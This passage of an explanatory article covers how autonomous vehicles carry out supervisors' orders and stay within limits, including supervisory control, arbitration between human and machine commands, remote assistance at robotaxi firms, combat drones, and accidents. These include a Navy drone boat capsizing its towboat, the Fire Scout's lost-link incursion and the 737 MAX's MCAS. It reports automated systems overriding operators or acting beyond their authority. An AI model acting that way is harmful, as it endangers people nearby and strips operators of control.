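# Whether autonomous vehicles follow their supervisors' orders and limits

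## What does it mean for a vehicle to follow orders and stay within limits?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, boat or aircraft that can travel for some time without a person working its controls. Several programs control it. In a driverless taxi, one program uses camera and radar signals to locate nearby objects, another picks a path, and a third converts the path into steering and braking. Often a fourth detects imminent collisions and can brake by itself. Together these programs form the vehicle's machine crew, and each program or device in the crew is a subsystem. A supervisor is any person or body entitled to tell the vehicle where to go or to set limits on where, how fast and in what manner it may travel.

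A vehicle's behaviour can differ from its supervisor's instructions. During a US Navy test, for instance, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat towing it and threw the captain into the water, according to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which draws on Reuters reporting. Describing precisely what went wrong in such a case requires a vocabulary, much of which researchers developed for undersea robots and aircraft cockpits well before driverless taxis were available.

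### Supervisory control

The central idea is to leave planning and judgement to a person and give the movement itself to a computer. It comes from underwater work, where it was a compromise. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what was then known about operating underwater vehicles remotely, especially their arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, remote arms were clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed on its own.

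Engineers call this supervisory control. The person programs the computer now and then and receives information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. It measures, compares the measurement with a target, corrects, and measures again. A car holding its lane repeats this loop many times a second, while the person who chose the destination may not touch anything for twenty minutes. This arrangement also makes the distance between person and vehicle matter less. A one-second delay on the radio link can make direct remote steering unstable, because each correction arrives too late. When the fast loop runs on board, the same delay only slows how quickly the person can assign tasks and learn the results.

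An experimental arm at the same MIT laboratory shows how an operator and a machine can divide the work. To have the arm unscrew a nut, the operator recorded a starting position and a short list of commands. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled gently. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on its thread and the program repeated the turn. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free and the program moved on. The operator did not specify how many turns to make. She could interrupt by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button that froze everything until she signalled again. Taking over was still awkward because the stick and the arm were usually in different positions at that moment.

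Much newer machines offer the same choice. The US Navy's GARC is a 16-foot uncrewed boat. According to Military Times's *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), operators can either drive it manually (direct control) or give it a target to follow (supervisory control), one boat at a time or as a swarm. An operator who says "follow that ship" hasn't specified rudder angles, passing distances or what to do when the ship enters a harbour. The software decides all of these, and any of its decisions may differ from what the operator meant.

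### How much the machine does

Sheridan and Verplank also introduced a famous ten-level scale of automation. In the version usually cited, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 up it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards, down to nothing at level 10. The engineering body SAE also ranks automation in cars on a single scale, from level 0 to level 5.

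*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single level of automation can't describe the whole system. For example, a driverless taxi might stop at a fallen branch and ask a distant employee whether it may go round. The taxi gathers the images, works out that something blocks the lane, and does the steering, but the employee decides. Automation is therefore high at every stage except the decision. Separating the stages also makes it easier to locate the cause of a failure, since a car that never detected a stop signal needs a different repair from one that detected the signal and drove on.

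Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a critique in which David Kaber of North Carolina State University noted the objection that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. The levels also don't specify who is allowed to do what. A level describes how the work is split, and a program can do a large share of the work somewhere it isn't permitted to do any.

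### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

*Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes four concepts that everyday talk about being "in charge" conflates. Control means influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controlling party prefers. Ability means having the skill and means, including resources such as time, to perceive, choose and act. Authority is what a person or machine may do, and it has two layers: permission to steer and permission to change who steers. Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns in advance and that others judge afterward.

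Control, ability, authority and responsibility can each lie in a different place, as an invented example shows. A delivery van is on a test run in thickening fog, with an employee in the driver's seat. The driving software has control because it is steering, but its cameras are losing the lane. The emergency brake works by radar and has the ability to stop the van in time, but the designers let it only sound an alarm while the driving software is on. The employee has the authority to take over, but has been reading a delivery list and needs several seconds to make sense of the road. The company has responsibility under the terms of its test permit. There are therefore four defensible answers to the question of who is in charge of the van.

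Flemisch and colleagues propose that, in such arrangements, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The employee had more authority than ability, at least for those few seconds, which breaks the second part of the rule. The brake had more ability than authority, which the rule allows, even though the brake could have prevented the crash. The rule therefore identifies people whom a design has set up to fail, but it doesn't establish when a capable machine should get more authority.

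The same paper describes how HAVEit, a European project, divided these things in experimental cars. The software could normally only suggest a change of mode. A mode is a state of the control software that determines which subsystem is in charge and what a given input does. The software could start a handover itself if it could not handle the conditions or the driver seemed drowsy or distracted, and it could take more control for emergency braking or when a driver ignored repeated alarms. Before giving up control, it waited for a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as force on the wheel or a pedal. If there was no such sign, it brought the car to a safe stop. In an emergency the driver could still override the car, even when too slow to respond effectively. The designers knowingly broke their own rule by allowing this, because the law at the time required it.

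Waiting for a clear sign guards against a situation in which nobody is steering, because the driver believes the software is and the software has the driver recorded as steering. Flemisch and colleagues call this a control deficit. They consider it more critical than a control surplus, in which both try to steer, because it can cause a crash, whereas a surplus mostly annoys the driver.

### Orders, boundaries and the people who set them

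An order is an instruction to do something, stop something or go somewhere. It lasts from when a supervisor issues it until the vehicle finishes the job or a supervisor withdraws it. A boundary is a standing limit that applies whatever the current order is. A farmer may send a drone to photograph one field and then another, but "stay below 120 metres" covers both flights and the trip between them. Boundaries can concern a place, a speed, a mode or a kind of action. The broadest is the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and areas that a company designed its automated vehicle for and in which the vehicle may operate.

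The difference matters when checking compliance. For most orders, checking the result is enough, but a limit has to hold at every moment, including when nobody has ordered anything, such as while a boat is being towed. Some limits are written into software, as coordinates or as rules in a policy language (a notation that programs can check). Others appear only in a manual or a permit. These bind the people who read them, but an autonomous vehicle will cross them even if its code has no faults, because nothing in the code represents them.

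An autonomous vehicle can have several kinds of supervisor. A remote operator may send orders to a taxi, and a fighter pilot may direct a drone flying alongside. The operating company sets the service area, and regulators attach conditions to permits. Designers are also supervisors in a sense, since they decide in advance what each subsystem may do. Some supervisors have no connection to the company, such as a police officer directing traffic, a firefighter closing a street or an air traffic controller. The police officer has full legal authority over the car but can't log in to its control system, so she gives her order by raising a hand. The car detects this with the same cameras it uses to detect pedestrians. Its perception software has to recognise both the gesture and that the person making it is entitled to do so, because a passer-by's hand signal looks much the same.

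Orders and limits can also conflict. When an officer waves a car across a solid line, she is ordering it to break a limit that normally applies. Designers have to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority, using a rule that engineers call arbitration. If they haven't written a rule for a particular case, the vehicle's behavior will depend on how its programs happen to interact.

### Four ways it can turn out

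Overreach occurs when a subsystem acts where or when it has no authority to act. For example, a survey boat might have a station-keeping program that runs the thrusters to hold the boat over one spot on the seabed, with authority to do so only in open water. If somebody ties the boat to a quay and leaves the program on, the tide may move the hull two metres. The code would then work as its author intended and start the thrusters to correct the boat's position, even with a man handling the ropes beside them.

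Non-execution means that a valid order doesn't take effect, or stops having effect while it still applies. For example, an operator tells a drone to return to base. The drone turns and flies toward base for twenty seconds, but then the mission planner reloads its old waypoints and the drone resumes its survey. The drone would pass a test that checked only whether it responded to the order.

A vehicle can also follow an order exactly when the order itself is wrong. If a dispatcher swaps two digits in a coordinate, a crop-spraying aircraft could fly to the neighbour's organic farm and spray it as instructed. Any measure of obedience would count this as a success, which is a good reason not to use obedience as the only measure.

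Refusal is harder to score. A remote operator tells a shuttle bus to pull forward, and the collision-avoidance program holds the brakes because its laser scanner has detected something low in front of the bumper. The refusal is right if the object is a child in the camera's blind spot, but wrong if it is steam from a drain and the shuttle is blocking an ambulance. The rule, the code and quite possibly the log entry are the same in both cases. Designers usually hold that the human must have final authority over the automation. *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that whether this is correct depends on the context, and uses probability theory to examine cases in which the machine itself starts the transfer of authority.

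Permission distinguishes refusal from non-execution. The shuttle's designers authorised its braking program to hold against an operator's command, but nobody authorised the drone's planner to cancel a recall. Without that permission, the shuttle's braking would be overreach, even if it saved the child. Classifying an event therefore depends on a written record of who may decide what. Where none exists, two honest investigators could classify the same event differently.

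A vehicle can fail to follow orders without having motives. The station-keeping program only subtracts one position from another and turns a propeller. It has no will, though words like "disobeyed" and "rogue" suggest one. In the Navy's case, TRT World reports that a person with direct knowledge of the towing accident and of a later collision between two drone boats blamed both faulty software and mistakes by people. Among other problems, according to this person, the boats' built-in systems had failed to communicate properly with autonomy software from outside. This explanation is an ordinary one, but it is provisional because the source is anonymous and the Navy declined to comment.

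### Looking for failures between the parts

If problems often arise between parts that each work on their own, checking the parts one at a time will miss them. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the consultancy Synoptix, base a method on this idea in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in the project, before anyone has built the system.

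Their method starts with a diagram in which the human and the machine each run a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. Wherever an action by one side becomes something the other side observes, the analyst marks an interaction. Each interaction then gets two sets of questions. The first concerns the person's intent: is she using the machine's output as the designer meant, or is this misuse, abuse or disuse? The second set concerns the machine's behaviour and has six parts:

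- how often the output is acceptable (accuracy)
- whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern (bias)
- whether the same input always gives the same output (variability)
- whether a small change of input causes a large change of output (stability)
- how the machine handles and reports its confidence (uncertainty)
- how it copes at the edge of its design domain or just beyond (robustness)

The analyst adapts the resulting failure types to the application, then traces each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

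The worked example is an imaginary program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. Larwood and colleagues based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Their table of failures includes a recommended sequence that keeps changing and a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in the time available. In separate tests, each of the program's sequences may be acceptable and the controller competent. But when she uses the program under pressure, she may learn to ignore it, which is disuse, or accept its advice without understanding it, which the framework counts as misuse.

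Tracing also shows how one part can worsen or absorb the fault of another. A signal that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker when the reading hovers near 50%. The flicker stops if the next program in line ignores small changes, but it may grow if that program is just as sensitive to them. Testing the first program alone cannot show which will happen.

Larwood and colleagues have not tried the method on a working system, and they present it as an addition to established safety and human-factors analysis. It also has a more specific gap for vehicles, because all six questions about the machine concern the quality of its output and none covers whether the subsystem had permission to produce it. The station-keeping program at the quay could be accurate, steady, justifiably confident, and well within the range of tides it was built for, and so pass all six. To catch it, an analyst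 would have to add a seventh question, about authority, and apply it to the links between programs as well as those between program and person.

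## How does an operator's command become a movement?

An investigator checking whether a subsystem had permission to act has to know the route a command takes and which programs can change it. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped in a narrow street behind a lorry that is unloading. The software sends a request for help, and an employee several hundred miles away studies the camera pictures and draws a path around the lorry that partly crosses the centre line. Eight steps follow her decision: issue, radio link, checks, interpretation, planning, arbitration, actuators and a report that the taxi has moved. Any of them can lose, delay, alter or reject her command.

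### From the screen to the wheels

Much of what is public about these steps comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, after he asked how their staff help driverless vehicles remotely. In one letter, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explained that employees of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can advise a truck but have no way to steer it. The letters describe how each company intends its system to work, but they don't prove that it always works that way.

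An employee can issue only the commands her screen offers. At Tesla, these include a short nudge forward or backward, a new destination, door locks and a system reboot, according to the company's letter. Software also determines which car she can contact. Tesla's assigns her a car from a queue of requests, and Waymo's matches each request to an employee certified for that type of problem. The process can fail at this point because nobody is free to answer, or because the employee misreads the pictures and issues the wrong command.

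The command then travels as data over a mobile network, which may lose or delay it. If the command is lost, the taxi stays where it is, but a command that arrives twenty seconds late could send the taxi into a gap that an oncoming van has since filled.

For this reason, a vehicle should check a command's age as well as its sender. According to its letter, May Mobility, another of the seven companies, requires digital certificates for connections to its vehicles, and its software blocks commands that have expired or that the sender isn't authorized to give. The vehicle must also be in a mode that accepts the command. Before a Tesla accepts direct control, it checks its connection quality and the health of its own systems. If a car rejects a command because of its mode and doesn't send back a reason, the employee may not be able to tell whether the car rejected the command or the network lost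 it.

Software then interprets the command by converting the line the employee drew on a flat picture into the road positions the taxi needs. An error in this conversion changes the command, even though nobody has refused it. For example, she may have left half a metre between her line and the lorry, but the converted line touches the lorry's mirror.

The planner turns those positions into a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point, and tests it against the objects the sensors have detected. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make room, the employee again suggested merging, and the car merged.

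If no other source of command objects (the arbitration step, which needs more space), the trajectory goes to the actuators, the motors and valves that move the steering, brakes and throttle. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, give the formula for the steering motor in a driving simulator that they built:

τ = k_p(θ_A − θ) + k_i ∫(θ_A − θ) dt

Here θ_A is the steering angle the software has requested, θ is the actual angle and τ is the motor's torque, or twisting force. The constants k_p and k_i set how strongly the motor responds to the present gap between the two angles and to the gap accumulated over time. If a driver holds the wheel still against the motor, the accumulated gap grows, and the motor pushes harder the longer she holds on. The researchers reset the accumulated gap to zero whenever the wheel had matched the requested angle for five readings in a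 row, so that it did not affect the next manoeuvre.

Finally, the vehicle reports back, and the report can be late too. At Motional, a robotaxi company, data takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the staff and 80 to travel the other way, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an analysis of companies' answers by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An "accepted" message confirms only that a command passed the checks, so the recalled drone that went back to its survey could have sent one accurately.

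### When two commands disagree

The employee's path may conflict with other commands before it reaches the steering. For example, the emergency braking program may have detected someone stepping out from behind the lorry, or a test driver may be holding the wheel. Designers can settle these conflicts with four basic arbitration rules, which they often combine.

A fixed-priority rule ranks the sources of commands in advance. If emergency braking ranks above remote commands, the vehicle brakes whenever both are active. The rule is easy to test, but the ranking doesn't depend on which source is right, so emergency braking overrides a remote command even when the braking program has misclassified a plastic bag as a dog.

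A veto lets one source block a command without replacing it. For example, the taxi's software may reject the employee's line because a pedestrian is standing on it. Vetoes tend to keep the vehicle where it is, which is usually safe in a side street but dangerous on a level crossing.

Traded control gives the whole task to one party at a time. For example, a driver presses a button to engage cruise control and taps the brake to take over. Because the two parties' commands are never mixed, most of the danger is in the handover. Bhardwaj and colleagues list known problems, including the time a full transfer takes, confusion over who is responsible, and a person taking over without understanding what the vehicle or the traffic is doing.

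Blending combines both commands continuously:

u = αh + (1 − α)m

The human's input is h, the machine's is m, and the actuators receive u. The weight α ranges from 0 (full machine control) to 1 (full human control).

Blending can fail badly even when both inputs are sensible. Say an obstacle stands in the middle of the lane. The human steers 10 degrees left to pass it, and the machine steers 10 degrees right. Counting left as negative and setting α to 0.5,

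u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

and the car drives straight into the obstacle, although either command alone would have missed it. A different weight may not help. With α at 0.7 the car turns 4 degrees left, which could still be too little. The average of two safe paths is safe only if nothing lies between them. When the human steers 10 degrees left and the machine 6 degrees left, the blend of 8 degrees is probably fine.

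### Two drivers, one steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it, so she can feel when it is steering differently from her. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare this to two people moving a piece of furniture. The driver tightens her grip and tenses her muscles to override the motor, and relaxes to let it steer.

A simplified model connects this to the blending formula. Treat the driver and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards the angle it favours, with stiffness k_h for the driver and k_m for the motor. The wheel settles where the pulls balance:

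k_h(h − u) = k_m(m − u) × (−1)

Solving for u gives the blending formula again, with α = k_h / (k_h + k_m). The driver can now change the weight α by tensing her muscles, whereas before a designer fixed it in advance. If she becomes three times as stiff as the motor, α rises to 0.75 and the car in the example turns 5 degrees left. She and the motor can still cancel each other out, but she feels the wheel resist and can overcome it by pushing harder. With ordinary blending and no shared wheel, she could turn her own wheel 10 degrees while the road wheels stayed straight.

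Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this arrangement with two forms of traded control, using 11 drivers in their simulator. In the first, which they called Autopilot, the driver took over by pressing a button. In the second, Active Safety, the software took over when it predicted a collision. The vehicle moved at a constant 10 metres per second (22 mph) along a track with ten obstacles on its centreline. On each run, they hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the software.

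Sharing control in any of these ways reduced collisions with the hidden obstacles, compared with the driver or the software driving alone. The shared wheel performed best overall. Autopilot did worst when the software had missed the obstacle, and Active Safety did worst when the driver had missed it. But all these forms of sharing also led to occasional collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the software could detect. Steering inputs that cancelled each other out could explain these collisions, as could a badly timed takeover. The researchers had already tried to reduce conflict by having the software plan from the wheel's current angle, so that its path would tend to follow a turn the driver had begun.

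The drivers knew that some obstacles would be hidden, and they used a basic simulator with a fixed seat and a single screen. The ranking of the three schemes may not hold for someone who has gone months without a reason to distrust the software.

### How far a vehicle travels during a delay

A driver in the seat feels the motor's resistance at once, but a remote operator learns of it only after a network delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 0.25 seconds for its remote staff abroad and 0.15 seconds for those in the United States. In 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travels about 1.1 metres at 10 mph and 7.3 metres at 65 mph.

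When someone steers remotely, the delay occurs twice, because the picture has to reach her and her response has to travel back. If the delay is 0.25 seconds each way, and assuming she reacts in half a second, which is not pessimistic, the vehicle responds one second after an event. By then it has moved 4.5 metres at 10 mph, roughly its own length, or 29 metres at 65 mph.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established an equivalent figure for giving a vehicle remote advice. May Mobility reported one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission matters more because its staff can drive the vehicles remotely.

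Waymo told Senator Markey that delay depends much more on the route through the network than on physical distance, noting that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replied that the overseas centres are still two-thirds slower. Both are correct, but in Waymo's design the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time a person needs to look and answer. The whole exchange takes several seconds, and the design depends on the car driving itself safely in the meantime.

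### Advice at Waymo, remote driving at Tesla

Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers questions or suggests a path while the vehicle's software keeps driving. Tesla permits both remote assistance and remote driving, in which the remote person steers, accelerates and brakes.

According to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. They can't watch every car, and Waymo doesn't ask them to. They wait in a pool until a car sends a request. The car keeps driving while it waits, and in most cases resolves the problem itself before an agent answers. The software can use or reject the agent's advice. Being able to reject advice protects passengers only if the software can detect that the advice is bad. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

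Operators only advise Waymo's cars, with one narrow exception. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed the car moves only 22 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so a delay of that length hardly matters. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey.

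In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. The operator can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla requires the car to be stationary before direct control begins, instead of moving at 2 mph or less.

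Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla's reports include five collisions that happened while a remote operator was in control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays the news site Electrek's analysis of the federal data.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Reported speed |
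|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Kerb and metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* recounts that, in the July 2025 crash, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. In Tesla's description of the Houston case, quoted by Electrek (2026), the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road, then moved onto a grassy slope during the recovery and struck a "hidden tree stump". Tesla reported only property damage in Houston and in both August crashes.

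Every crash speed was below the 10 mph limit, so on this evidence the cars stayed within it. The limit kept the crashes minor but could not prevent steering errors. Delay may have contributed to those errors, and so may camera views that show low or close objects poorly. Tesla's letter mentions limits on speed and acceleration during remote driving but no automatic stop for obstacles. It is unclear whether the car's own braking can still override the operator, though a car's contact with a parked SUV at 0.4 mph gives some reason to doubt it.

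The five crashes can't be turned into a crash rate because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over. Comparing them with ordinary driving would also be unfair, since operators mostly take control when a car is already in difficulty. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that a count of requests would be of little use because the software resolves most of them on its own. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired she thinks companies keep the figures private because they would show how limited the systems are. Publishing the number of requests sent and the number of answers that changed what the car did would do much to settle the dispute.

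### Tactical orders to a combat drone

A fighter pilot has no time to draw paths for a second aircraft, so the US Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accept broad orders from the pilot of a crewed jet. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, a drone built by Anduril, through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software on the drone interpreted and carried out in real time.

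Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. A February 2026 test with an older drone, the MQ-20, gives some idea of the commands a pilot can give. According to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026), the pilot could move waypoints, order combat patrols and assign "threat engagement tasks". The software fills in the details, as it does when the Navy boat is told to follow a ship, so its interpretation affects the final movement far more than when a Waymo agent suggests a path around a lorry.

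The Air Force separates that interpretation from the flying. Mission software works out how to carry out the order, and a flight control system keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned design, specifies how the two connect. AviationPros reports that the Air Force has used it to put Collins Aerospace software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a Collins flight of more than four hours in which staff enabled the autonomy mode from a ground console and an operator then sent mission-level commands.

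A common connection between the mission software and the flight controls should let the Air Force replace the software without rebuilding the controls. It also gives engineers a fixed point at which to check a command before it reaches the control surfaces. One way to do this is run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over before a complex controller breaks a limit. But the connection also adds a place where two programs can interpret the same command differently. If one company's program sends an altitude above sea level and another's reads it as height above the ground, each may pass its own tests while the aircraft flies at the wrong height.

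Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's software has since flown several drones in formation and through tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. But the accounts of these tests come from the Air Force and its contractors, and they give no failure rates. Nobody outside the programme can tell how many commands the pilots sent, how many the software misinterpreted or how many a pilot had to repeat. The Air Force still has to learn how the drone copes with electronic interference and interrupted communications, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*.

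### When the link drops

Engineers use "lost link" to mean both a loss of communication between vehicle and supervisor and the behaviour they program for it. That behaviour is in effect an order the supervisor gives before departure, which applies if no further orders can arrive. For road vehicles, the order is usually to stop somewhere safe. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks may leave the freeway if nobody answers a request. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, so its stored order has to include a route.

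On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to follow a preprogrammed route over a nearby airfield, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. About 75 minutes after takeoff, the operators lost their link to it. A Navy spokesman explained in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that a program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to land. Instead it flew about 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city.

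FlightGlobal reported that the operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. That took about half an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that a user's action had contributed, so the software may not have been the only cause.

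The helicopter did not carry out its stored order to return, and it entered the restricted area because nothing else kept it out. A second ground station saved the flight, but designers can't count on one being in range. The stored order runs only when the link is lost and operators can't correct the vehicle as they usually would. Engineers therefore have to test the order by deliberately cutting the link, with enough empty space around the vehicle for it to go the wrong way safely.

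## How does a subsystem come to act beyond its authority?

The Fire Scout crossed into restricted airspace after it failed to carry out its stored order. A program can also take a vehicle past its limits by acting when it should have stayed idle, even if its code runs as written. Accidents have shown at least three ways this can happen. Someone may remove a lock by mistake, as happened with a Navy drone boat in 2025. Designers may give a program more power over the controls than their safety analysis assumed, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Or a routine that suits most situations may run in one where it does harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with an injured woman underneath it.

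Investigators published hundreds of pages on a 737 MAX crash and on the Cruise accident, but the only public accounts of the boat accident are a short Navy statement, news reports and a passage in a book.

### A lock removed by mistake

At 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025, in the marina at Channel Islands Harbor in California, a drone boat capsized the boat towing it. The fullest account is in *Project Maven* (2026), journalist Katrina Manson's book about the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage.

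In that account, support vessels were towing several of the Navy's GARC drone boats out to sea. The Pentagon wanted to test two rival autonomy programs on them, one made by L3Harris and the other by Anduril. During the tow, the drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. Nobody was to switch it on until the boats were well out to sea, and each boat had a safety lock to keep the mode off until then.

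An operator on the dock then accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on one of the drone boats running L3Harris software. This turned on the boat's autonomy mode, which required the software to keep it 80 metres from every other object, including the towboat it was tied to. The drone sped away with the rope still attached, repeatedly slowing and accelerating, and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow. The towboat's captain had no way to control it. His boat capsized and threw him into the water, and the drone turned back and advanced quickly towards the towboat. The captain of another towboat steered between the drone and the man in the water, while a third crew pulled him out. He was not seriously injured. The episode lasted three minutes.

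The 80-metre rule is itself a limit, and a sensible one in open water, but the drone could not satisfy it under tow. If the rope was 20 metres long (an invented figure), the drone could get no more than about 20 metres from the towboat however hard it pulled. It would always be short of the required 80 metres, so the program would keep commanding the engine to pull. In trying to keep to one limit, the drone broke another that mattered more. The rule explains the first part of the accident, but not why the drone turned back towards the capsized boat, since doing so reduced the distance. Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

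In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said a preliminary investigation indicated that the drone had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had produced the command, and would not confirm that the drone was a GARC.

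This version is compatible with Manson's, but neither fully explains the accident. Removing a lock should only make a mode available. Something else has to select it, and Manson writes only that it had "somehow turned on". A fault in the connection between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software could have done this. An anonymous source blamed such breakdowns in the Reuters report of 20 August 2025, but was describing both this accident and the later collision between two drone boats, so it is unclear which breakdown occurred in which accident. If the towed boat did have one, the operator's mistake was only part of the cause.

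L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had shown it could control a mix of platforms from different manufacturers. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomy products, told Reuters that the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the software. L3Harris did not explain in either statement why the autonomy mode came on. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. The pause came after the later collision, and the unit declined to comment on it, so the pause is weak evidence of who was at fault in the marina.

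The Navy stopped the exercise for a safety review and added new procedures. According to Manson, the boats also received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. The display should reduce mode confusion, in which people mistake what state a machine is in. The button addresses a weakness in the original lock. The limit was on the boat's distance from harbour, but the lock responded to a message, which an operator could send while the boat was still among the moorings. Someone on a dock is much less likely to press a button on the boat by accident. But the button doesn't measure distance, so someone who deliberately enabled autonomy too early could cause the same accident.

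### More power over the controls than the analysis assumed

Although the Boeing 737 MAX is a crewed airliner, it carried a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could move part of the tail without the pilots requesting it. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on its way from Jakarta to Pangkal Pinang, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

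Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, traces MCAS to the aircraft's larger engines, which would have made the plane unstable in some rare flight conditions. Boeing used the program to counter this without having to certify a new type of aircraft or require more pilot training. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

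Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) listed MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as a contributing factor in its final report on the Lion Air crash, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that this sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees on the accident aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether anyone had properly tested the repaired sensor after it was installed.

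A constant error of this size does more than trigger the program once. Write a for the true angle of attack:

measured angle = a + 21

Suppose that MCAS acts whenever the measured angle exceeds 12 degrees (an invented threshold). It will then act whenever a + 21 is greater than 12, so whenever the true angle a is above −9 degrees, as it always is in ordinary airliner flight. If the true angle is 4 degrees, the sensor reports 25. The program lowers the nose until the true angle is 1 degree, but the sensor still reports 22. A control loop normally stops correcting once the measurement reaches its target. With this sensor, the nose could drop a long way and the reading would still be above the threshold, so the program would keep lowering it.

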